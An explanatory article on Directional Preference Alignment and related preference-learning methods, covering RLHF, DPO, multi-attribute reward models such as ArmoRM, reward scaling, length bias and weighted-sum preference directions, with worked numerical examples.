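# Arithmetic control of language model preferences: Directional Preference Alignment and related methods

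## Why one reward score does not fit every user

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) trains a single language model to adjust its answers to a user's stated preferences. The prompt includes these preferences as a short list of numbers, one for each scored quality of a response, such as its helpfulness or length. Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced the method in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* in February 2024 and presented it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They designed it to address a weakness in the usual way of training chatbots, which combines many people's judgements into one score per response.

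### How a language model learns from preferences

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that does this well is not necessarily a good assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

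It starts with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 further to imitate them. Writing answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write one, so the contractors also ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The developers used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to return a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

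The link between rankings and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

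In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

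A reward model is only trustworthy on text resembling what it saw in training, and a model free to chase the score will wander off into text where the score means little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

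where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far apart their output probabilities lie. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started; a small one lets it pursue the reward. The penalty also helps to preserve variety, since without it the model tends towards a single high-scoring answer.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip most of this machinery. The penalised objective has a known best solution:

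$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two responses. What remains is a loss that involves only the language model and its reference:

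$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This is DPO. It needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and in tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters it matched or beat PPO. But the reward has only gone out of sight. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and with it the assumption that each response has one score.

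### Three users and two responses

Nothing in these formulas identifies the person who is judging. Wang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three users. Users 1 and 3 prefer response B to response C, while User 2, who likes concise answers, prefers C. Take B to be the longer of the two. (The paper's text at one point calls C the more verbose, which cannot be right if User 2 likes concision.)

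If we pool the three judgements, B wins two thirds of the time. Any pair of Bradley-Terry scores with $r(B) - r(C) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ fits this, so the reward model ranks B above C, and collecting more judgements from the same mix of users will not change that. By the best-solution formula above, training then multiplies the reference model's odds of B against C by $2^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model wrote B and C equally often, the trained model writes B two thirds of the time with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become 1,024 to 1, so the model almost never writes the short answer, even though one user in three prefers it. Setting $\beta = 1$ does not help User 2 much either, because the model's output does not depend on who is asking. User 2 still gets the long answer two thirds of the time, and Users 1 and 3 get the short one a third of the time.

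Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the user's identity as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgement but is absent from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others. With two responses, this is the majority's choice. They give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If, for example, 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from the extra paragraph and 20% each gain ten, mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 units per user.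 The fitted reward still favours leaving it out, because comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Regression on numerical ratings would recover the average if people rated on a common scale, but it would still produce a single reward for all users.

With three or more responses, unlike with two, the Borda winner (the response with the highest average win rate) can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose three users out of five rank A over B over C, and the other two rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, but B has a higher average win rate because it beats C unanimously. The reward model therefore puts B first, against the majority's preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticizes RLHF in general for this. The result depends on how developers gather the comparisons, although some users' preferences lose out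 either way. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

Experiments bear out the simpler prediction. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model trained on data in which the majority favoured one target and supplied ten times as much data as the other users. The model scored behaviour that matched the majority's target too highly. It also learned to prefer safe behaviour to unsafe, which all the users wanted, so a single score does its job where people agree. (The behaviour here consisted of trajectories in reinforcement-learning tasks, not text.)

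InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about which answer was better about 73% of the time, though they had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions. Some of their disagreement must have come from carelessness rather than taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In that study, 15,000 people in five countries read everyday prompts and chose among responses written to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English-language answers of 21 leading models clustered in a region that covered only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The study tested values and provides little evidence about length or helpfulness, so it supports the case against a single score more than it supports any particular list of attributes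 to replace it.

### Disagreement and the Condorcet paradox

Wang and colleagues call the conflict between their three users an instance of the Condorcet paradox. This is not quite correct, because the paradox needs at least three responses and a cycle of majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example: one third of people rank $y_1$ over $y_2$ over $y_3$, another third rank $y_2$ over $y_3$ over $y_1$, and the last third rank $y_3$ over $y_1$ over $y_2$. Two thirds then prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because it would need $r(y_1) > r(y_2) > r(y_3) > r(y_1)$. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if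 no such cycle exists.

With only B and C, no cycle can occur, and one score can represent the majority accurately. It still fails to represent User 2, who disagrees with the majority. The argument for DPA is therefore easier to make than the reference to Condorcet suggests, because it does not depend on how common cycles are. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings of three responses produce a cycle. That share approaches 100% as the number of responses grows if people draw their rankings independently at random, but real preferences may not follow that pattern. A method that lets each user set the weights does not need to resolve the paradox, because cycles arise from combining different people's rankings, and the model answers each user according to that user's weights alone.

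### Comparing results on several attributes

Once a response has more than one score, "better" needs a definition. Consider four models with average scores for helpfulness and brevity, where higher is better on both attributes:

| Model | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 7 |
| S | 5 | 4 |

One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Q dominates S, so a user who cares only about these two attributes has no reason to choose S. None of P, Q and R dominates another. P suits a user who wants help at any length, and R suits a user who wants brevity above all. The Pareto front is the set of results that no other achievable result dominates, so if these four are all the achievable results, the front consists of P, Q and R. Nobody knows the full set of achievable results for a real language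 model, so researchers draw an empirical front through the results they have obtained.

Many papers compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), P, Q and R each dominate a rectangle. Together the rectangles cover an area of 40, made up of horizontal strips measuring 8 by 2, 6 by 3 and 3 by 2. S lies inside that area and does not increase it, while a new model scoring 7 and 4 would raise the total to 42. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains that the measure is appealing because it favors both closeness to the true front and spread along it, and because a set that dominates another always receives the higher value. However, a hypervolume is hard to interpret without its reference point, because the researcher chooses that point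 and the choice can reverse a ranking. From (0, 0), R alone covers 21 and P alone covers 16, but from (2, 0), P covers 12 and R only 7.

### What DPA proposed

DPA replaces the single score with several. A reward model rates each response on a number of attributes, and each user supplies weights that set how much each attribute counts and whether more of it is better or worse. Wang and colleagues scale the weights to length one, so that they describe a direction. For example, ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ rewards helpfulness and penalizes verbosity. The user's reward is the sum of the attribute scores, each multiplied by its weight, and one model is trained to earn a high reward for whichever direction is in its prompt. User 2 can then ask for shorter answers without changing anything for Users 1 and 3. The first experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and two attributes, helpfulness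 and verbosity.

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) was proposed as an alternative to two existing practices. One was to combine several attribute scores with fixed weights, which gives all users the same compromise. The other was to use different models for different preferences. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) studies a reward model for each user or cluster of users, and notes that one person's comparisons may be too few to learn from. Rewarded soups, a 2023 method, trains one language model per attribute and blends their parameters to match a user's weights, so the operator has to store every model and compute a new blend for each new set of weights. DPA needs only one model, and users change their preferences by changing the prompt. SteerLM, also from 2023, already used a single model that reads attribute numbers, but its users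 name target scores, such as a helpfulness of 10 with a verbosity of 1, and it may be that no response to the prompt can reach them. DPA avoids this problem because users who give weights are asking only for the best available trade-off. This still assumes that users can express their tastes as numbers and that the reward model measures the attributes they care about.

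## Scoring a response on several attributes

DPA's reward model learns from ratings instead of comparisons. It returns one number per attribute, so a user can only ask for some combination of those attributes.

### The ten-output reward model

Suppose that judges have rated a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ on $k$ attributes, and write their ratings as a list $r(x,y) = \langle r_1, \dots, r_k \rangle$. The reward model $\tilde r$ has to predict the whole list. Wang and colleagues train it with a regression loss:

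$$\min_{\tilde r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)}\, \big\| \tilde r(x,y) - r(x,y) \big\|_2^2$$

The loss sums the squared errors across attributes and averages this total over the rated responses. Ratings, unlike comparisons, record how far apart two responses are. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating. If half the judges would give a response 4 for helpfulness and the other half 2, the best prediction is 3. So the averaging that DPA was meant to avoid still happens within each attribute, and users can set the weight on helpfulness but can't change how the model judges it.

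Wang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B and attached a linear layer to its last hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes just before it would predict the next token. The layer turns that list into ten scores. They kept the ordinary next-token loss as well as the regression loss, because it made the scores more accurate with no downside that they observed.

Five of the outputs predict ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, and the other five predict ratings from UltraFeedback. Haoxiang Wang's model card for the reward model includes a worked example. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a list of nine words that includes "Beautifully" and has "Stunning" twice.

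| Output | Predicted score (0–100) | Converted to 0–4 | Human rating (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer helpfulness | 69.0 | 2.9 | 3 |
| HelpSteer correctness | 69.6 | 3.0 | 3 |
| HelpSteer coherence | 76.2 | 3.3 | 4 |
| HelpSteer complexity | 33.5 | 1.2 | 2 |
| HelpSteer verbosity | 35.9 | 1.3 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback overall score | 63.8 | – | – |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 55.6 | – | – |
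| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 68.7 | – | – |
| UltraFeedback honesty | 59.6 | – | – |
| UltraFeedback helpfulness | 46.5 | – | – |

HelpSteer scores are converted back to the human scale by subtracting 10 and dividing by 20, so ratings of 0 to 4 correspond to scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The prediction is close for helpfulness and correctness, and about 14 points too low for verbosity. The two outputs named "helpfulness" differ by more than 22 points on the same nine words. They predict the ratings of different judges who worked from different instructions, so there is no reason to expect them to match.

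DPA's two attributes use only five of these ten outputs. "Helpfulness" is the average of four UltraFeedback outputs (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness), which is 57.6 here, and "verbosity" is the HelpSteer output, 35.9. With the preference direction ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, the list of synonyms scores 0.8 × 57.6 − 0.6 × 35.9, or about 24.5. A longer response with a helpfulness of 65 and a verbosity of 50 would score lower, at 22. For a user who cares only about helpfulness, the longer response would score higher, at 65 to 57.6.

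### Where the ratings come from

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how NVIDIA collected the first dataset. (Its first author, Zhilin Wang, is not the Haoxiang Wang of DPA.) The team gathered 10,459 prompts, about half written by the data company Scale AI and the rest generated from templates, and had a 43-billion-parameter model write four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States then rated each response by itself, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To qualify, they had to complete a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

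The guidelines define verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can receive different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. A DPA user who asks for less verbosity is asking for an answer that is short for its prompt, which a word count measures only roughly.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) replaces the annotators with GPT-4. For each of 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each, about 256,000 in total. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on the four aspects that DPA later averaged. To keep the ratings consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of every score, showed it all four responses at once and asked it to explain its scores.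 In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score.

Cui and colleagues also averaged the four ratings and compared the averages with the overall score. On four sets of human comparisons, a reward model trained on the averages (together with some older data) picked the preferred response 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for one trained on overall scores. About three quarters of the difference came from one of the four sets. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects may give a more precise assessment, or that GPT-4 may be more consistent when it rates four responses side by side. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

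Averaging also hides trade-offs between attributes. A response rated 5 for instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness but 1 for truthfulness averages 4, the same as a response rated 4 on all four. With the weights used in DPA's experiments, these two responses can receive different scores only if they differ in verbosity, even though the reward model has an output for truthfulness.

UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so Wang and colleagues scored its responses with the verbosity output they had trained on HelpSteer. HelpSteer's responses come from a single model and average 497 characters. UltraFeedback's come from 17 models and average 305 tokens, which is more than twice as long at about four characters per token. The verbosity scores are therefore an extrapolation from shorter responses. DPA also combines verbosity ratings from HelpSteer's annotators with GPT-4's ratings for its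 other attribute, although HelpSteer's creators wrote that they found GPT-4's ratings hard to trust without human checks.

### Why a weight needs a scale

When a weighted-sum reward ranks several responses to one prompt, only the differences between their scores matter. Adding 10 to every verbosity score therefore leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling every verbosity score has the same effect as doubling the weight on verbosity.

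Suppose that helpfulness scores typically differ by 5 points between responses and verbosity scores by 20. Equal weights then give verbosity four times the influence of helpfulness. With weights of ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, a typical difference in helpfulness changes the reward by 4 points, and one in verbosity changes it by 12. A user who chose these weights to put helpfulness first would therefore get a reward in which brevity has three times the influence of helpfulness.

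Reward models can differ far more than this. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for examining reward models, reports that the scores of the two responses in a pair typically differ by 4 to 10 units with a model called Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 with one called ArmoRM. If someone added the two models' scores with equal weights, ArmoRM would contribute about 1% of the difference.

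DPA's rescaling to 0–100 only partly solves the problem, because it gives all the rating scales the same range but not the same spread. In HelpSteer, where every attribute is rated from 0 to 4, the standard deviation is 0.99 for correctness and 0.77 for coherence. The spread of a single attribute can also differ between datasets. Helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.98 in HelpSteer and 1.27 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024). Averaging four ratings, as DPA does for helpfulness, narrows the spread unless the four are perfectly correlated. Prediction narrows it too. With an ideal regression, the spread of the predicted scores equals the spread of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between scores and ratings, so an attribute that the reward model predicts badly has less influence than its weight suggests.

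The usual remedy is to standardise each attribute by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $z_i = (r_i - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$. In the example, this restores the intended ratio of four to three. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead maps every HelpSteer2 attribute to the range from 0 to 1. This is simpler but, like DPA's 0–100 scale, leaves the spreads unequal.

To standardise scores, a developer must choose which responses to measure the spread over. Nearly all answers to a prompt asking for the capital of France will be equally helpful, so dividing by the spread within that prompt would exaggerate trivial differences. Dividing by the spread over the whole dataset avoids this, but then an attribute counts for more on some prompts than on others. A developer can also replace scores with ranks, so that a response's score is the share of other responses it beats. Ranks have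 no units, and one extreme score cannot dominate them. However, they discard the size of the gaps between responses, and measuring those gaps was the reason for collecting ratings instead of comparisons.

The overall scale can matter even when there is only one reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that, in training with a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can therefore produce different language models. DPA avoids this problem because it trains on the highest-scoring of several responses, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

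### Helpfulness and length

The attributes remain correlated even on a common scale. In HelpSteer, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings is 0.26. A response one standard deviation more helpful than average is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation more verbose, or nearly 5 points on DPA's scale.

This matters because training on one attribute moves any other that varies with it. The formula for the best solution to the penalised objective, given in the previous section, shows by how much. If the training is light (that is, if $\beta$ is large compared with the differences in reward), the average score on attribute $j$ shifts by approximately

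$$\Delta_j \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i v_i \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and the covariances describe the reference model's responses to a prompt. Nothing in this sum makes $\Delta_j$ zero when $v_j$ is zero. A user who gives length no weight at all, with ⟨1, 0⟩, will still get longer answers if the more helpful answers tend to be longer. To hold verbosity steady the user has to give it a negative weight. For standardised attributes with a correlation of 0.26, that weight is about −0.26 for every unit of weight on helpfulness, which makes the neutral direction roughly ⟨0.97, −0.25⟩. DPA selects responses instead of following this formula, but the tendency is the same, and Wang and colleagues relied on it when they decided that they never needed to train on a positive weight for verbosity.

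Studies differ on how strongly helpfulness is linked to length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies on making responses longer to a surprising extent. The link was weaker in the human ratings of *HelpSteer2*, where the correlation of helpfulness with verbosity fell to 0.06 and its correlation with response length was 0.08. DPA, however, takes its helpfulness score from GPT-4's ratings. ArmoRM was trained on the same GPT-4 ratings, among others, and most of its attributes correlated highly with verbosity.

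*PIKA* (2025) examined the scores that a reward model gave to five candidate responses for each of 5,000 prompts. Length correlated with reward at 0.31, the chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest candidate won on 30.8% of the prompts. The paper reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor, but the longest of five candidates would win only 20% of the time by chance.

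A correlation cannot show whether a reward model favours length itself or the useful detail that long answers often contain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. All five reward models tested failed to do this. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers, while several of the newest models penalised them and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated their training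 data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think that this overcorrected it.

So we can no longer assume that a helpfulness score rises with length, because the direction depends on the reward model. If the score already penalizes length, a user's negative weight on verbosity would add to that penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that can raise a score.

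### ArmoRM and its nineteen attributes

A few months after DPA, Haoxiang Wang and several of the same co-authors built ArmoRM, a reward model with more attributes and an explicit correction for length (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). Its 19 outputs predict ratings from eight datasets. They cover the ten attributes in DPA's reward model, plus safety, five qualities of computer code, and several general quality scores.

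They started with an existing Bradley-Terry reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and froze it. They then trained only a linear layer on top to predict the 19 attributes, which an ordinary CPU could handle. No response had ratings for all 19, so the loss skipped the missing ones. They rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. They also kept similar attributes from different datasets separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because the judges had followed different rubrics.

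To deal with verbosity, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute,

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

and choose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses. (They use the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so does not depend on units.) This does in advance, for every attribute, what a DPA user would otherwise have to do with a negative weight. The correlation is only zero on the responses that they measured, however. On other responses, including those that a language model learns to write in pursuit of the corrected score, it need not be.

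A second small network, the gating network, takes the prompt and returns 19 nonnegative weights that add up to one. It should put most of the weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and on other attributes when the prompt is a mathematics problem. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, ArmoRM with its gating network scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model inside it and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of having many attributes, because the gating network was trained on ten additional datasets of comparisons, including 80,000 pairs on mathematical reasoning.

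ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, not the user, so two people who ask the same question get the same ranking of answers. Its output is still a single score, improved and built from readable attribute scores. Other researchers can ignore the gating network and use the attribute scores as separate axes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for example, mixes pairs of these scores to simulate different preferences, and tests the trained models partly on attributes not used in training.

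### Finding the axes in comparisons

For every attribute so far, someone had to choose a name, write a rubric and pay for ratings. Comparisons between responses are cheaper and far more plentiful. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the axes can come from comparisons alone, and call the resulting models Decomposed Reward Models.

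The method uses the fact that the last step of a reward model is usually linear. If $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden state for a response, the reward is $w^\top \phi(x,y)$, and the list of numbers $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. For each of 550,000 comparisons, Luo and colleagues computed the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and the rejected response:

$$z = \phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$$

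They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. This yields as many directions as the hidden state has numbers, 2,048 or 4,096 depending on the model. Each direction $w_i$ defines a separate reward, and they used the first 100 directions.

Scores along these directions are uncorrelated over the comparisons that produced them, whereas scores for helpfulness and verbosity are correlated. But the directions have no names, and their signs are arbitrary, so a direction that tracks humour may point towards more of it or less. The analysis orders the directions by how much the responses differ along them, which need not match how much people care about them.

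Since nobody can write down a weight for "direction 37", the method estimates the weights from a few of the user's own comparisons:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

Here $L_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of direction $i$ on those comparisons, so directions that predict the user's choices well receive more weight. Luo and colleagues tested this on five categories of preference, such as humour and scientific rigour, with five example comparisons from each. With hidden states from a reward model based on Gemma-2B, the weighted directions predicted 90.0% of the remaining choices, while a single reward trained on the same data predicted 71.4%. With a reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figures were 93.1% and 84.4%.

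Random directions achieved much of this gain. When Luo and colleagues replaced the directions from principal component analysis with 100 random ones and fitted the weights in the same way, accuracy on the Gemma model rose to 84.8%, more than two thirds of the original improvement. On the Llama model, the better of two random sets reached 87.5%. The principal directions were consistently better on this test, but having many directions and a few examples from the user also helped a lot.

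The evidence that single directions stand for recognisable attributes is weaker. One direction in the Gemma model predicted 96.4% of the choices about humour, against 69.0% for the single reward. But it was selected as the best of 100 directions on the test data, which inflates its score, and it also tied for best on user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine what each direction measures, and they warn that some may unintentionally capture harmful preferences.

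### Attributes that the reward model misses or misjudges

Wang and colleagues say the reward model is DPA's main limitation. If its scores are biased, fine-tuning may magnify the bias, and if it does not detect harmful content, the language model may learn to produce it. None of the reward model's ten outputs measures safety, so users cannot set a weight for it. ArmoRM's safety output would help if it is accurate.

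If a reward model misjudges an attribute, the control can appear to work while making responses worse. Fein and colleagues added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, and the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also gave wrong answers a higher score when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. If a helpfulness score behaves like this, a user who turns up helpfulness will also get answers that sound more certain than they should, and the score will still rise.

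An attribute with no output of its own also changes, because the formula for $\Delta_j$ applies whether or not the attribute is scored. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with length and confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, which amounts to a weighted-sum reward with a negative weight on length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy dropped on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

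This experiment used one fixed penalty on the number of tokens, whereas DPA uses a rated verbosity score with many different weights, so the effect may differ in size. However, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another attribute. They include ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity among the methods at risk, and none of the 30 published works on such corrections that they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule the problem out. They advise measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the responses a model writes after training, regardless of which one the correction was meant to change.

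## What it means to add, scale or turn a preference direction

Attribute scores decide between responses only once a user's weights combine them. Wang and colleagues write the weights as a direction $v$ and define the reward as a weighted sum:

$$R(x,v,y) = v_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + v_k r_k(x,y), \qquad v_1^2 + \dots + v_k^2 = 1$$

Researchers in optimisation call this linear scalarisation. The condition on the right gives $v$ a length of one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, whose helpfulness and verbosity scores are accurate and on comparable scales. The last three columns of the table show the rewards for three users with different directions.

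| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward with ⟨1, 0⟩ | Reward with ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ | Reward with ⟨0.707, −0.707⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 80.0 | 22.0 | 7.1 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 50.0 | 31.0 | 24.7 |

The user who cares only about helpfulness gets A. The user with weights ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩ gets B, which scores one point higher than C, and the user with equal weights of opposite sign gets C. Only differences within a column affect the choice, so A's reward of 80 for the first user and 7.1 for the third doesn't mean that the third user would be less satisfied overall.

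Many papers use weights that are never negative and add up to one. DPA's weights can be negative, and a pair such as 0.707 and −0.707 adds up to zero, so no rescaling can make it add up to one. A developer who prefers the usual kind of weights can score brevity (100 minus verbosity) instead of verbosity and give it a positive weight. For given weights, this adds the same constant to every response's reward, so the ranking doesn't change.

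### Turning a direction

With two attributes, a single angle $\theta$ describes the direction, since $v = \langle \cos\theta, \sin\theta \rangle$. The three directions in the table lie at 0°, about −36.9° and −45°, and DPA's experiments stayed between 0° and −45°. To find where the choice switches from A to B, set their rewards equal:

$$80\cos\theta + 70\sin\theta = 70\cos\theta + 40\sin\theta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \tan\theta = -\tfrac{10}{30} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \theta \approx -18.4^\circ$$

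The same calculation for B and C gives $\tan\theta = -\tfrac{20}{25}$, so $\theta$ is about −38.7°. A therefore wins from 0° to −18.4°, B from there to −38.7°, and C beyond that.

A user can turn the direction from −19° to −38° without changing the response, but one more degree replaces B with C, which is 20 points less helpful and 25 points less verbose. Near a switching angle, two responses can differ this much even though their rewards for the user are almost equal. At −39°, C earns 29.4 and B earns 29.2.

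The lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* describe this as typical of problems with finitely many solutions, where a region of weights often gives the same solution. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, so its output usually changes in smaller steps. These steps also occur at different angles for different prompts, so the average score changes more smoothly than the score for any single prompt.

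Even when results change smoothly as a direction turns, equal turns can change them by unequal amounts. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains that evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced results because the weights correspond to the slope of the Pareto front, which may change quickly in one place and slowly in another. Suppose an answer with helpfulness $h$ needs a verbosity of at least $h^2/100$, for any $h$ up to 100. The best helpfulness for a direction at angle $\theta$ is then $50\cos\theta/|\sin\theta|$, capped at 100. Five evenly spaced settings from 0° to −45° give helpfulness scores of 100, 100, 100, 75 and 50, so all of the change happens in the second half of the range.

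A user can't predict this from the weights alone. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and asks for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but gets a model that doesn't behave as intended. The paper suggests that providers offer users a small set of models or presets to choose from, with sample responses.

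Their algorithm, PALM, finds such a set, relying on a proof that when two lists of weights are close, the best model for one is nearly the best for the other. A finite number of models can therefore serve every possible user to within a chosen tolerance. The proven limit on that number grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but in practice the algorithm needs far fewer training runs than there are points on its grid of weights. "Nearly the best" is measured by the weighted-sum reward, so B would score very well for the user at −39° even if that user immediately noticed that the answer was too long.

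### Adding directions

Suppose the users with ⟨1, 0⟩ and ⟨0.707, −0.707⟩ share an assistant and want one setting for both. Their directions add up to ⟨1.707, −0.707⟩, which has length 1.848. Dividing by that length gives ⟨0.924, −0.383⟩, at −22.5°, halfway between the two. With this setting, A scores 47.1, B scores 49.4 and C scores 40.5, so both users get B, which neither ranked first.

This happens because the weighted sum is linear:

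$$(u+v)^\top r = u^\top r + v^\top r$$

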